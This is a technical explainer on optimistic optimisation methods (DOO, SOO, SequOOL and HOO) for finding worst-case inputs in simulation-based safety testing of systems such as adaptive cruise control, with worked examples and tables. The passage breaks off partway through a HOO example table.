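# Optimistic optimisation (DOO, SOO and HOO) for finding worst-case inputs in simulation-based safety testing

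## What is a worst-case search in a simulator, and why is random sampling often too slow?

Optimistic optimisation is a family of algorithms for finding the highest value of an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of computation. They grew out of bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing repeatedly among options whose values are learned only by trying them. The algorithms divide the input space into regions, keep dividing the promising ones, and place each new evaluation in the region that could hold the highest value by an optimistic estimate.

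Engineers use optimistic optimisation to test products that can hurt people when they fail, such as driver-assistance systems and battery chargers. Much of this testing happens in simulation, because road tests are slow and dangerous when the accidents of interest are rare, and formal proofs of safety seldom scale to a complete car. The unknown function scores how badly a simulated run went. Its highest value corresponds to the worst outcome that the tested conditions can produce, and looking for that value is called a worst-case search. A simple alternative is to try conditions at random, which works well until failures become rare.

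### One car braking behind another

A car follows another on a motorway under adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a set distance to the vehicle ahead. The car in front brakes hard. In *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*, Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues (2025) used the commercial driving simulator SILAB to study how close the following car comes to the one in front. This example has every part of a worst-case search.

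The tester may set two numbers, the speed of the front car before it brakes (24 to 32 metres per second) and the speed to which it brakes (15 to 20). The two ranges together form the *parameter space*, and one pair of speeds is a setting. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses the term "logical scenario" for a fixed story with ranges like these. It also notes that an automated vehicle may meet a virtually infinite number of situations. The two ranges cover only a tiny part of these, and a search within them cannot find a failure that lies outside.

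In each run the follower starts 1.75 seconds behind the front car and drives slightly faster. When the gap has closed to 1.5 seconds, the distance that the cruise control tries to hold, the front car brakes. The follower takes time to react and has limited braking power, so the gap drops below its target. The program records the shortfall at every time step and divides the largest one by 15 metres to get the value of the *criticality function*, κ, for that setting. Henning-Günther and colleagues chose 15 metres because no run fell short by more. They set the threshold at 0.85, so a *critical event* is a run in which the gap falls more than 12.75 metres short of its target, whether or not the cars collide. They leave the choice of threshold in real certification to manufacturers and authorities.

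The *simulation budget*, N, was 1,000 runs, and the runs were slow enough that the team repeated the whole experiment only 40 times. The simulator was *deterministic*, meaning that the same pair of speeds always gave the same κ. The team deliberately kept it that way by feeding the cruise control exact positions. A simulated radar would have added noise, so two runs with the same speeds could have given different values of κ.

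The score needs as much care as the simulator, because a search that receives only "pass" or "fail" has no guidance until it happens to find a failure. A κ of 0.7, by contrast, suggests that similar inputs are worth testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choices of score. For collision avoidance, it is often the smallest distance between two vehicles during a run. Where engineers have written the requirement as a logical formula, they can compute its "robustness", a number for how far a run stays from violating the formula. Low values mean danger for both measures, so the search minimises them, whereas it maximises κ.

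### Three goals that call for different searches

Testers may want a single worst case, a map of every setting that fails, or the probability of failure. A search that is good for one of these can be poor for the others.

A *worst-case input* is a setting at which κ is at or near its maximum. If κ exceeds 0.85 there, the requirement is broken and the engineers have a concrete run to study. Falsification is a weaker version of the same task, in which any violation will do. A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of coupling several simulators (*co-simulation*) to assess maritime systems, treats falsification as a form of safety assessment that supplies no formal proof. A guarantee on how close the search gets to the maximum would partly make up for this. Suppose an algorithm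 provably ends within 0.1 of the true maximum and reports 0.70. Then no setting in the parameter space reaches 0.85, provided the assumptions behind the guarantee hold.

Mapping the failing region takes a different kind of search from finding the worst case. *Testing a Battery Management System via Criticality-Based Rare Event Simulation* (Grujic, Henning and colleagues, 2021) aims to cover the set of critical settings as fully as the budget allows. A search that homes in on the worst case covers that set badly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the main drawback of falsification methods, which tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the failing region unexplored. In the braking case, the tester would end up with hundreds of nearly identical pairs of speeds and would not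 know whether a second, separate danger zone exists.

To calculate the probability of failure, p, the tester must also specify how likely each setting is. Henning-Günther and colleagues assumed that every pair of speeds in the two ranges is equally likely. Under that assumption, p is the share of the rectangle's area in which the follower comes too close, which is a poor guide to how often this happens on real roads. The tester also cannot estimate p just by counting the failures found in a worst-case search, because the search targets failures. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting the results.

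Corso and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into falsification, failure probability estimation and the search for the most likely failure. They do not include mapping the failure region. The braking example has no single most likely failure, because every pair of speeds is equally likely.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

*Plain Monte Carlo* means drawing settings independently at random from their distribution, running the simulator on each one and counting the failures.

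If a single run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05. For small p, taking logarithms gives a minimum N of about ln 20 / p, or roughly 3/p. Henning-Günther and colleagues assume that severe failures of a carefully built system have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁶, which would require about 3 million runs. At one minute each on one machine, these would take more than five and a half years.

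Solving the same formula for p shows that 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 270. The exact two-sided 95% interval for p, which Henning-Günther and colleagues compute for their own case, is 0 to 0.00368.

Estimating the failure probability p takes far more runs than finding one failure. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, N, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(pN)). *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, gives the single-run version, √((1 − p)/p), and notes that it grows without bound as p shrinks. A target relative error of e therefore takes about 1/(p·e²) runs when p is small. For p = 10⁻⁴ and e = 10%, that is a million runs, the figure Grujic and colleagues also quote.

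Equivalently, the tester must observe about 1/e² failures for a relative error of e, whatever p is, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. Henning-Günther and colleagues write that a probability of 10⁻⁶ requires about 10⁶ runs. That many runs would produce one failure on average and a relative error of 100%, so the figure gives only the order of magnitude at which estimation starts to make sense. A 10% error would require about 10⁸ runs. These errors are all one standard deviation, and a tester who wants to be within 10% with 95% confidence needs nearly four times as many runs.

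Some teams do run enough random simulations to measure rare failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated a car meeting another at an intersection in four variants. In one variant, 707,200,000 random runs produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 3%. The four variants together took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster, or more than 400 runs a second, which is possible only with a very light simulator.

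When a simulator is too slow to run many times, random sampling often finds no failures. In the braking case, most of the 40 Monte Carlo repetitions, at 1,000 runs each, contained no critical event. This is expected, because one batch of the team's own improved method put the probability of a failure between about 3 and 10 in 100,000, which gives 1,000 random runs only a 3% to 9% chance of hitting one. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system in a simulated highway cut-in, while plain Monte Carlo found none.

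Still, unlike its rivals, random sampling assumes nothing about the shape of κ. Grujic and colleagues note that it requires only the ability to run the simulator at any setting and read off the score. The formulas above hold even if the function jumps, oscillates or spikes, and they hold for any number of parameters. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) describes this generality as a strength and slow convergence as a weakness. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Where failures are fairly common, there is little reason to use another method. In the battery charger that Grujic and colleagues tested, about 0.7% of random settings failed, so about 400 runs would have been enough to find a failure with 95% confidence.

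To do better, a tester has to use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Bandit theory is about how to do that.

### Slot machines and optimism

The standard example is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown average payoffs. Playing the machine that looks best so far is *exploitation*, and trying the others to learn more about them is *exploration*. Pulls on a machine that looks poor may be wasted, but it may look poor only because the gambler has tried it twice and been unlucky. A gambler who only exploits can therefore get stuck on a mediocre machine for ever. Plain Monte Carlo only explores, so it never uses earlier results to choose the next sample.

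Optimistic optimisation takes its name from the principle of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which Munos (2014) sets out in *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The player assumes the most favourable world that is reasonably compatible with the results so far and does what would be best in it. In practice, the player computes an upper estimate for each machine and pulls the one with the highest estimate. A widely used rule adds a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2s) to the machine's average payoff so far, where t is the number of pulls on all machines, s is the number on this one, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

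Suppose machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 100 pulls and machine B 0.5 over 4 pulls. A's upper estimate is 0.6 + 0.26 = 0.86 and B's is 0.5 + 1.32 = 1.82, so the player pulls B. If B still averages 0.5 after 100 pulls, both bonuses are 0.28, and A's upper estimate is higher, at 0.88 to B's 0.78. The rule is appealing because it corrects wrong guesses. If a machine is worse than hoped, the extra pulls bring its estimate down. Munos shows that the expected number of pulls on any inferior machine grows only with the logarithm of the total number of pulls.

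A simulator has infinitely many possible settings, and no budget can test them all even once, so the results at one setting must carry some information about its neighbours. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026; first appeared in 2015) compares optimisation without any such assumption to looking for a needle in a haystack. The paper, like others, makes the mild assumption that κ falls no faster than some fixed rate around at least one worst-case input. The methods rely on this *smoothness*, whereas plain Monte Carlo does not assume it.

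### The partition tree

To apply optimism to a continuous space, the algorithms cut it into *cells* and record the cuts in a *partition tree*. The root, at depth 0, is the whole parameter space, which in the braking case is the rectangle of starting speeds from 24 to 32 metres per second and final speeds from 15 to 20. Grujic and colleagues scale all ranges to the same length, then halve each cell along its longest side. The first cut would separate starting speeds below 28 from those above, and the next would halve the range of final speeds, leaving four cells at depth 2. Ten rounds of halving give 1,024 cells, each about 0.25 by 0.16 metres per second.

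One run in each of those small cells would exceed the budget of 1,000, and most of the runs would land where nothing dangerous happens. An optimistic algorithm instead grows the tree unevenly. It gives each cell, explicitly or implicitly, an *optimistic bound*, which is the criticality observed there plus an allowance for how much higher κ could be elsewhere in the cell. The allowance shrinks with depth as the cells get smaller, so a large cell with a middling result can outrank a tiny cell with a good one. This makes the algorithm explore large cells while it keeps splitting cells with high values into very small ones. Valko, Carpentier and Munos (2013) describe the search in *Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization* as a hierarchy of small bandit problems, one at each fork of the tree.

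### Two ways to keep score

Researchers measure these algorithms by their *simple regret* or their *cumulative regret*. Simple regret is the gap between the true maximum of κ and the κ of the setting the search reports. If the maximum is 0.97 and the search reports a setting with 0.94, the simple regret is 0.03. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all runs, of the gap between the maximum and that run's κ. A search that finds the maximum on its last run, after 999 harmless ones, has zero simple regret but a large cumulative regret.

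The gambler cares about cumulative regret, because every bad pull costs money. A tester looking for one worst case cares about simple regret, because a harmless run uses only simulator time. *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness* (Munos, 2011), which introduced DOO and SOO, judges them by simple regret, meaning the quality of the final recommendation. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues), a later version of a 2008 conference paper, presents HOO and analyses its cumulative regret.

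Bubeck and colleagues note that if a search reports one of its tried settings, picked at random, its expected simple regret is at most its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of runs. An upper bound on cumulative regret therefore gives an upper bound on simple regret, though not necessarily a good one. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and Munos (2008) proved that, for a finite number of options, the smaller a strategy's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret, because a strategy that spends few runs on inferior options learns less about them.

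Neither measure accounts for how much of the failing region the search covers. Low cumulative regret means that most runs land near the maximum, so the search finds many critical events, but they may all be in one corner of the region. A study that reports success as a count of failures found may therefore be of limited use to a tester who wants to map the region.

### The methods side by side

The choice of algorithm depends on whether the simulator is deterministic or noisy, and on whether the tester can say in advance how fast κ may fall away from its maximum. With noise, the highest reading may be a fluke, so the algorithm has to average several runs to evaluate a cell. "Unknown" smoothness means that the tester need not supply the rate, but the guarantees still require that it exist. Bartlett, Gabillon and Valko (2018), in *A simple parameter-free and adaptive approach to optimization*,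 sort the main methods by these two criteria, and the table follows their classification.

| Method | Simulator | Smoothness | Year | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOO (deterministic optimistic optimisation) | deterministic | known | 2011 | Munos |
| SOO (simultaneous optimistic optimisation) | deterministic | unknown | 2011 | Munos |
| SequOOL (sequential online optimisation) | deterministic | unknown | 2018 | Bartlett and colleagues |
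| HOO (hierarchical optimistic optimisation) | noisy | known | 2008 | Bubeck and colleagues |
| StoSOO (stochastic SOO) | noisy | unknown | 2013 | Valko and colleagues |
| POO (parallel optimistic optimisation) | noisy | unknown | 2015 | Grill and colleagues |

The methods listed under "unknown" differ in generality. Bartlett and colleagues note that StoSOO extends SOO only for a limited class of functions, and that POO, which runs several copies of HOO with different smoothness settings, covers a wider class. SOO still needs one setting from the user, a limit on the tree's depth.

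The braking case is in the deterministic half of the table, and nobody knows beforehand how steeply its κ drops away from the worst pair of speeds. So SOO and SequOOL are the natural candidates, and Henning-Günther and colleagues ran SOO.

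## How do the methods for deterministic simulators, DOO and SOO, choose the next run?

With a deterministic simulator, one run gives the exact value of κ at a setting, but κ could be higher by an unknown amount elsewhere in the surrounding cell. DOO accounts for this possible increase with an allowance that the tester supplies in advance. SOO doesn't need an allowance, but it usually needs more runs.

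Both algorithms begin with the whole parameter space as a single cell and one run at its centre. In the braking case, the front car slows from 28 to 17.5 metres per second in that run. If the algorithm then halves the range of starting speeds, the next two runs start from 26 and 30 metres per second. After that, the algorithm uses the results to choose where to run next.

### DOO step by step

DOO keeps a partition tree and stores, for each cell, the criticality at one fixed setting, usually the centre. A cell that the algorithm has not yet split is a *leaf*. The leaves cover the parameter space without overlapping, so a worst-case input always lies in exactly one of them. Munos gives DOO as a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to the following:

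1. Run the simulator at the centre of the whole parameter space.
2. For every leaf, compute the optimistic bound b = κ(centre) + δ(h), where h is the depth of the leaf.
3. Split the leaf with the highest b into K smaller cells and run the simulator at their centres.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then report the setting with the highest κ.

If a cell of depth h contains the worst-case input, κ at that input exceeds κ at the cell's centre by at most the allowance δ(h). All cells of the same depth have the same allowance. Testers usually write it as δ(h) = νρ^h, where ν is the allowance for the whole parameter space and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies the allowance at each level.

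Grujic and colleagues used this form for the battery charger. Their κ runs from 0 to 1, so its values at any two settings differ by at most 1, and they therefore set ν = 1. They had no similar argument for choosing ρ, so they tried ten values between 0.1 and 0.99.

### DOO on a tent-shaped function

Let κ(x) = 1 − |x − 0.7| for a single parameter x between 0 and 1. This function has its peak at x = 0.7, where κ = 1, and falls with slope 1 on both sides. Suppose the tester knows the slope but not where the peak is. Each split cuts a cell into three equal parts, so a cell of depth h has width 1/3^h, and no point in it is farther than half that width from the centre. The correct allowance is therefore δ(h) = 1/(2·3^h), which means ν = 1/2 and ρ = 1/3.

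The first run, at x = 0.5, gives κ = 0.8. With δ(0) = 0.5, the root has b = 1.3. It is the only leaf, so DOO splits it into thirds with centres at 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833. The middle third has the same centre as the root, so only the other two need a new run. The three values of κ are 0.467, 0.8 and 0.867. Adding δ(1) = 0.167 to each gives bounds of 0.633, 0.967 and 1.033, so DOO splits the right third next. The table shows the first four splits.

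| Split | Cell | κ at the three new centres | b of the three new cells | Runs so far | Best κ | Highest b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.467, 0.800, 0.867 | 0.633, 0.967, 1.033 | 3 | 0.8667 | 1.0333 |
| 2 | 0.667 to 1 | 0.978, 0.867, 0.756 | 1.033, 0.922, 0.811 | 5 | 0.9778 | 1.0333 |
| 3 | 0.667 to 0.778 | 0.985, 0.978, 0.941 | 1.004, 0.996, 0.959 | 7 | 0.9852 | 1.0037 |
| 4 | 0.667 to 0.704 | 0.973, 0.985, 0.998 | 0.979, 0.991, 1.004 | 9 | 0.9975 | 1.0037 |

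After nine runs, the best setting is x = 0.6975, with κ = 0.9975. An evenly spaced grid of nine points would have reached 0.978. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 600 draws for a 95% chance of getting as close to the peak as DOO did. The example favours DOO because the function has only one peak and the allowance matches its slope exactly. DOO needed fewer runs because it used only two of its nine on the left two thirds of the range.

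Splitting each cell into three parts also saves runs. Preux, Munos and Valko (2014), who try SOO on the test functions of an optimisation competition in *Bandits attack function optimization*, point out that with an odd number of parts, one new cell has the same centre as the old one. A three-way split therefore needs only two new runs. The two-way split that Grujic and colleagues used also needs two, because the old centre lies on the border between the halves. The same number of runs therefore gives cells a third of the old size instead of half. Munos counts the budget in splits, whereas a tester counts runs, and with either kind of split the number of runs is about twice the number of splits.

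### The upper cap that a known δ gives

The highest b in the table is an upper limit on κ over the whole parameter space. The worst-case input lies in one of the leaves. By the definition of the allowance, κ at that input is at most κ at the leaf's centre plus δ(h), which is the leaf's b, and the highest b is at least as large.

After nine runs the tester therefore knows that the maximum lies between 0.9975 and 1.0037. The simple regret is at most the gap between these values, about 0.006, which the tester can compute without knowing the true maximum. If the requirement were violated only at κ = 1.05 or above, the search could stop after three runs, because the highest b is then 1.033 and no setting can reach the threshold.

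A known δ would also give a cap for other sets of runs, such as 1.033 for the nine-point grid. DOO lowers the cap faster because it always splits the leaf with the highest b, and the cap cannot fall until that leaf is split. Lowering the cap may take more than one split, as in the second row of the table, where it stays at 1.0333.

By the same argument, DOO never opens a leaf whose b is below 1, the true maximum, because the leaf that contains the peak always has a b of at least 1. It therefore never opens the left third (b = 0.633) or the middle third (b = 0.967). During the search the tester does not know the true maximum, but can rule out any leaf whose b is below the best κ found so far. After nine runs, that leaves a single cell, from 0.691 to 0.704.

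All of this depends on the allowance being large enough. If κ had a narrow spike in the left third, away from its centre, the cap would be too low and DOO would never find the spike.

### When the allowance is too large or too small

In practice the tester rarely knows the slope. Suppose the tester in the example doubles the allowance, to δ(h) = 1/3^h. After two splits the middle third has b = 1.133, against 1.089 for the most promising piece of the right third, so DOO splits the middle third next. This slows the search. After nine runs the best κ is 0.985 instead of 0.9975, and the cap is still valid but is 1.022 instead of 1.004.

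With a quarter of the correct allowance, DOO makes the same nine runs and finds the same best setting, but the highest b is 0.9991, below the true maximum of 1. The tester would therefore have a false cap and could not tell from the results. On a function with several peaks, too small an allowance can also keep the search on a lower peak permanently, and Munos advises erring on the side of a larger allowance.

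The right ρ also depends on how the cells shrink. Grujic and colleagues need two cuts to halve both sides of a square, so if κ falls in proportion to distance, the matching ρ is about 0.71 per level. A much larger ρ need not make DOO explore widely, because DOO's choice depends on the differences between the allowances at different depths. With ν = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the allowances over the first ten levels differ by less than 0.1, so DOO chooses which leaf to split almost entirely by κ. With ρ = 0.1, the allowance is only 0.0001 by depth 4, and DOO again chooses almost entirely by κ. Both ends of the range that Grujic and colleagues tested therefore make DOO greedy, at least while the tree is shallow.

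A tester who cannot settle on one ρ could run several copies of DOO with different values, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and split the budget among them. Bartlett and colleagues consider this scheme with a number of copies that grows with the logarithm of the budget. They object that it covers only values of ρ down to the smallest one tried, and that the tester must still supply upper limits for the smoothness parameters. Another drawback for safety testing is that each copy produces its own cap, and the tester cannot tell which caps are valid.

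### SOO: splitting every leaf that could be the best

Without δ the tester cannot compute b, but can still rule out many leaves. Leaves at the same depth have the same allowance, so the one with the highest κ also has the highest b, whatever δ is. A shallow leaf has a larger allowance than a deep one, so if its κ is at least as high, its b is higher for every possible δ. If the deep leaf has the higher κ, δ determines which leaf has the higher b, so SOO splits both.

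Munos's pseudocode implements this as a series of sweeps from the top of the tree to the bottom. At each depth, SOO takes the leaf with the highest κ and splits it if that κ is at least as high as that of every leaf already split in the same sweep. Otherwise it splits nothing at that depth. The sweep ends at the bottom of the tree or at a maximum depth h_max(t), where t counts splits (starting from 1), and a new sweep begins at the top.

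The table shows the first four sweeps on the tent function, with h_max set too high to limit the depth. Each sweep goes as deep as the tree was when the sweep began.

| Sweep | Cells that SOO splits (κ at the centre) | Runs so far | Best κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 (0.800) | 3 | 0.8667 |
| 2 | 0.667 to 1 (0.867) | 5 | 0.9778 |
| 3 | 0.333 to 0.667 (0.800), then 0.667 to 0.778 (0.978) | 9 | 0.9852 |
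| 4 | 0 to 0.333 (0.467), then 0.556 to 0.667 (0.911), then 0.667 to 0.704 (0.985) | 15 | 0.9975 |

SOO departs from DOO in the third sweep. The middle third has κ = 0.8 at depth 1, and a smaller cell on the right has κ = 0.978 at depth 2. The smaller cell has the higher b with the correct allowance, but the middle third has the higher b with the doubled allowance. SOO has no δ and splits both. It does not split the left third in this sweep, because the middle third is the same size and has a higher κ. In the fourth sweep the left third is the only leaf at depth 1, so SOO splits it.

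SOO needs 15 runs to reach 0.9975, while DOO needs nine. The next improvement, to 0.9984, takes SOO 21 runs and DOO 11. The difference grows as the tree deepens, because each SOO sweep can take as many splits as the tree has levels. But SOO does open the left third, so it would have some chance of finding a second danger zone there.

Without δ, however, SOO gives the tester no upper bound on κ. After 15 runs, the tester knows only that κ reaches at least 0.9975 somewhere. SOO is proven to converge to the maximum, but the remaining error depends on the smoothness of κ, which the tester does not know. So when SOO finds no critical event, the tester cannot conclude from the runs alone that the requirement holds.

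SOO also does not depend on how the tester scales the score, because it uses only comparisons between values, as Preux and colleagues note. In the braking case, Henning-Günther and colleagues divide the shortfall by 15 metres, but SOO would try the same pairs of speeds in the same order with any other divisor. Squaring κ would not change the order either, as κ is never negative. DOO does depend on the scale, because δ is in the same units as κ, so a tester who multiplies κ by ten must also multiply δ by ten.

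In the battery study, the score κ stays at 1 once the charging time or the temperature passes a fatal value, so many settings can tie for the maximum. Munos's pseudocode lets SOO pick any of the tied leaves, so the programmer's tie-breaking rule determines which part of the tied region the search visits.

### What the depth limit does

The depth limit h_max(t) matters because each sweep splits at most one leaf per depth, so a sweep of a tree with 40 levels can use 40 splits. Suppose five cells at depth 3 look better than the one containing the maximum. SOO must split all five, one per sweep, before it splits the one containing the maximum. If each sweep also runs to the bottom of the 40-level tree, these five sweeps may use 200 splits.

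A low limit keeps the sweeps short, so SOO works through the shallow cells sooner. But it also stops SOO from cutting cells below a certain size, which limits the accuracy of the result. Munos describes this as a trade-off between deep and broad exploration.

The tent function doesn't need a depth limit, and adding one slows SOO down. With h_max(t) = √t, one of the settings Munos analyses, SOO cannot split a leaf at depth 2 until t = 4, or one at depth 3 until t = 9. It therefore uses its early splits on the large cells and needs 21 runs to reach 0.9975 instead of 15. On a function with several peaks of similar height, some of those extra splits could be useful.

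The depth limit reduces accuracy more when there are more parameters. A budget of 1,000 runs allows about 500 three-way splits, which limits the depth to √500, or about 22 levels. With two parameters and alternating cuts, each range is cut 11 times, which leaves cells 1/177,147 as wide as the range. For the starting speeds in the braking case, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a metre per second, far finer than needed. With ten parameters, 22 levels cut each range only about twice, and the smallest cells are still about a ninth as wide as the range.

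Preux and colleagues applied SOO to standard test functions with up to 100 parameters and limited the tree's depth to √((log N)³), which is about 51 levels for a million evaluations if the logarithm is natural. They cut along one parameter at a time in a fixed order, so along any branch SOO divided only about half of the 100 parameters. They report that other settings changed performance only slightly and with no clear pattern.

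Grujic and colleagues set the depth limit to h_max(t) = t^ε for the battery charger and compared four values of ε. SOO found the same number of critical events with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and slightly fewer with 0.6. Their 4,000 runs allowed about 2,000 two-way splits, and 2,000^0.7 is roughly 200 levels, much deeper than the tree needed to go. They also concluded that the limit did not meaningfully restrict the search when ε was 0.7 or higher. For a problem with two parameters and a smooth score, the tester probably doesn't need to choose h_max carefully.

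The choice matters more in theory. Munos recommends √t where the number of near-optimal cells stays constant as cells shrink, and t^ε with a small ε where it grows. Bartlett and colleagues object that the tester must then know which case applies. As a workaround, they mention running two copies of SOO, one for each case, with half the budget each.

### DIRECT, the forerunner

The idea of considering all possible allowances at once is older than SOO. Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", in 1993. It assumes that κ is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope nowhere exceeds some constant L, but the tester need not know L. In each round it splits the cells that would have the highest upper bound for at least one value of L.

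On the tent function, this explains why a search without a known δ should open the left third. Before the fourth sweep, the left third has κ = 0.467 at its centre and a half-width of 0.167. For slopes above 4, it has the highest upper bound of any cell. For slopes between 2 and 4, the cell from 0.556 to 0.667 has the highest bound, and for slopes below 2, the cell from 0.667 to 0.704 does. DIRECT would therefore split the same three cells as SOO. A tester could skip the left third only by ruling out slopes above 4.

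DIRECT assumes that the allowance is proportional to the size of the cell, whereas SOO covers any allowance that shrinks with depth. Valko and colleagues therefore describe SOO as an extension of DIRECT to any semi-metric. This makes SOO more cautious, since it may split cells that DIRECT would skip. SOO also needs κ to be well behaved only around a maximum. In 2011, Munos knew only of a proof that DIRECT reaches the maximum in the long run, but he could bound SOO's error after a given number of splits.

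### SequOOL: dividing the budget over the depths in advance

Bartlett and colleagues attribute SOO's slowness to opening cells at all depths at the same pace. They argue that it is less wasteful to finish with the large cells before moving on to smaller ones, because results at one depth determine which cells are worth opening at the next. Their algorithm, SequOOL, makes a single pass down the tree.

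The tester sets the number of splits, n, and the algorithm computes a maximum depth, h_max = ⌊n / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. It splits the root, and then at each depth h from 1 to h_max it splits the ⌊h_max/h⌋ leaves with the highest κ. Depth 2 gets about half as many splits as depth 1, depth 3 about a third as many, and depth h_max only one. Dividing n by the sum keeps the total number of splits within the budget.

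With n = 10 on the tent function, the sum is 2.93 and h_max is 3. SequOOL splits the root, all three thirds, the best cell at depth 2 and the best at depth 3. These six splits take 13 runs, and the best κ is again 0.9975. DOO took nine runs and SOO took 15.

With n = 1,000, h_max is 133. The formula assigns 133 splits to depth 1, 66 to depth 2, 44 to depth 3, 33 to depth 4, 13 to depth 10, and one to each depth from 67 to 133. With three-way splits, only 3 cells exist at depth 1, 9 at depth 2 and 27 at depth 3. SequOOL therefore splits all of them and starts choosing between cells at depth 4, where it splits 33 of 81.

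Because of the rounding and the missing cells at the top, the search performs only 472 of the 1,000 splits. Bartlett and colleagues point out both sources of waste and suggest replacing h_max with a larger number, chosen so that the total number of splits is as close as possible to n. A tester with a slow simulator should do this, since otherwise more than half of the budget goes unused.

SequOOL needs no tuning because the same schedule works for easy and hard functions. At each depth, some number C of cells have a κ so close to the maximum that the search could mistake them for the cell that contains it. If SequOOL splits at least C cells at that depth, the right one is among them. For a function where C is the same at every depth, this holds down to depth h_max/C. With 1,000 splits, that depth is 133 if C = 1, 26 if C = 5 and 13 if C = 10. The tester does not have to know C. A schedule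 designed for C = 5 would waste splits when C is 1 and could lose the maximum when C is 10.

In experiments by Bartlett and colleagues, SequOOL clearly did better than SOO on the "garland" function, a one-dimensional curve with many peaks for which C stays constant with depth. SOO did better than SequOOL on another one-dimensional function, for which the number of near-optimal cells grows with depth. Results on two artificial functions are weak evidence for choosing between the algorithms.

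How testers work may matter more. DOO and SOO do not need to know the budget in advance, unless h_max depends on it, so a team that finds time for another 500 runs can continue the same search. SequOOL fixes its schedule at the start. Bartlett and colleagues mention the usual remedy, the "doubling trick", in which the tester restarts the search with twice the budget each time the old one runs out. A restart can reuse earlier results, because a deterministic simulator would only reproduce them. SequOOL is better suited to a cluster of computers, however, because it selects all the cells at one depth before it opens any of them. The 33 splits at depth 4 in the example need 66 runs, which can all happen at the same time, while DOO has to wait for the two runs of each split before it can choose the next one.

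## How does HOO choose the next run when outcomes are random?

DOO and SOO judge a cell by a single run, so they need a deterministic simulator, but many simulators are partly random. *Optimistic Optimization for Statistical Model Checking with Regret Bounds* (Musavi, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a small car-following model as an example. The front car moves at a constant speed, and at each time step the car behind it either cruises or brakes at random. When the gap is wider than 3 units, it cruises with probability 0.85; otherwise it brakes with probability 0.85. The tester chooses the starting positions, which put the gap between 18 and 23 units. A run fails if the gap shrinks to 1 unit or less within a fixed number of steps.

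Each run returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester wants the start with the highest probability of failure, which one run is not enough to determine. Musavi and colleagues found that the probability of failure approaches 1 from every start over long runs, while over shorter runs it is highest when the cars start close together.

### Why one run is not enough

When outcomes are random, κ at a setting must be the average score over many runs there, and a search for the highest average can miss settings that cause failures. Suppose setting A scores 0.6 in every run, while setting B scores 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and 1.0 in the tenth. A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.19, but with a threshold of 0.85 only B ever violates the requirement. Scoring each run as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise avoids this, because the average is then the probability of failure, which is 0 for A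 and 0.1 for B. However, a near miss then scores the same as a run that is nowhere near failing.

Noise can also make some cells look more dangerous than others when they are not. If a search runs 100 cells once each and every cell has a 5% chance of failure, about five of the runs will fail. SOO would split those five cells before the others, although they are no more dangerous. Repeating each run solves the problem but uses up the budget. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, it takes 185 runs to be 95% sure that an average of scores between 0 and 1 is within 0.1 of the truth, so a budget of 1,000 runs would cover only five settings.

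HOO needs fewer repeated runs because it pools results from neighbouring settings. Each run counts towards the average of the cell it falls in and of every larger cell that contains that cell.

### One round of HOO

Bubeck and colleagues halve cells, so every cell has two children. For each cell in the tree, HOO stores the number of runs so far, T, and their average score. Each round uses one simulation run:

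1. Start at the root and keep moving to the child with the higher B-value, choosing at random if they tie, until reaching a cell that has had no run.
2. Run the simulator once at any setting in that cell.
3. Update T and the average for that cell and for every cell on the path back to the root.
4. Recompute the U-value of every cell in the tree.
5. Recompute the B-values, starting with the deepest cells and working up to the root.

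The two values, after n runs in total, are:

U = average + √(2 ln n / T) + νρ^h

B = min(U, the larger B of the two children)

A cell without a run has an infinite B, so HOO always picks an untried child over one it has already tried. The last term of U is the allowance that DOO uses, and the tester must again supply ν and ρ. The middle term allows for noise and, like the bonus in the slot-machine rule, shrinks as a cell collects runs.

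Suppose the tester of the car-following model varies only the starting gap, scaled from 0 (widest) to 1 (narrowest), and sets ν = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The table shows what HOO would do if the first four runs ended as listed.

| Run | Cell | Outcome | B of the left half | B of the right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | safe (0) | 0.500 | infinite |
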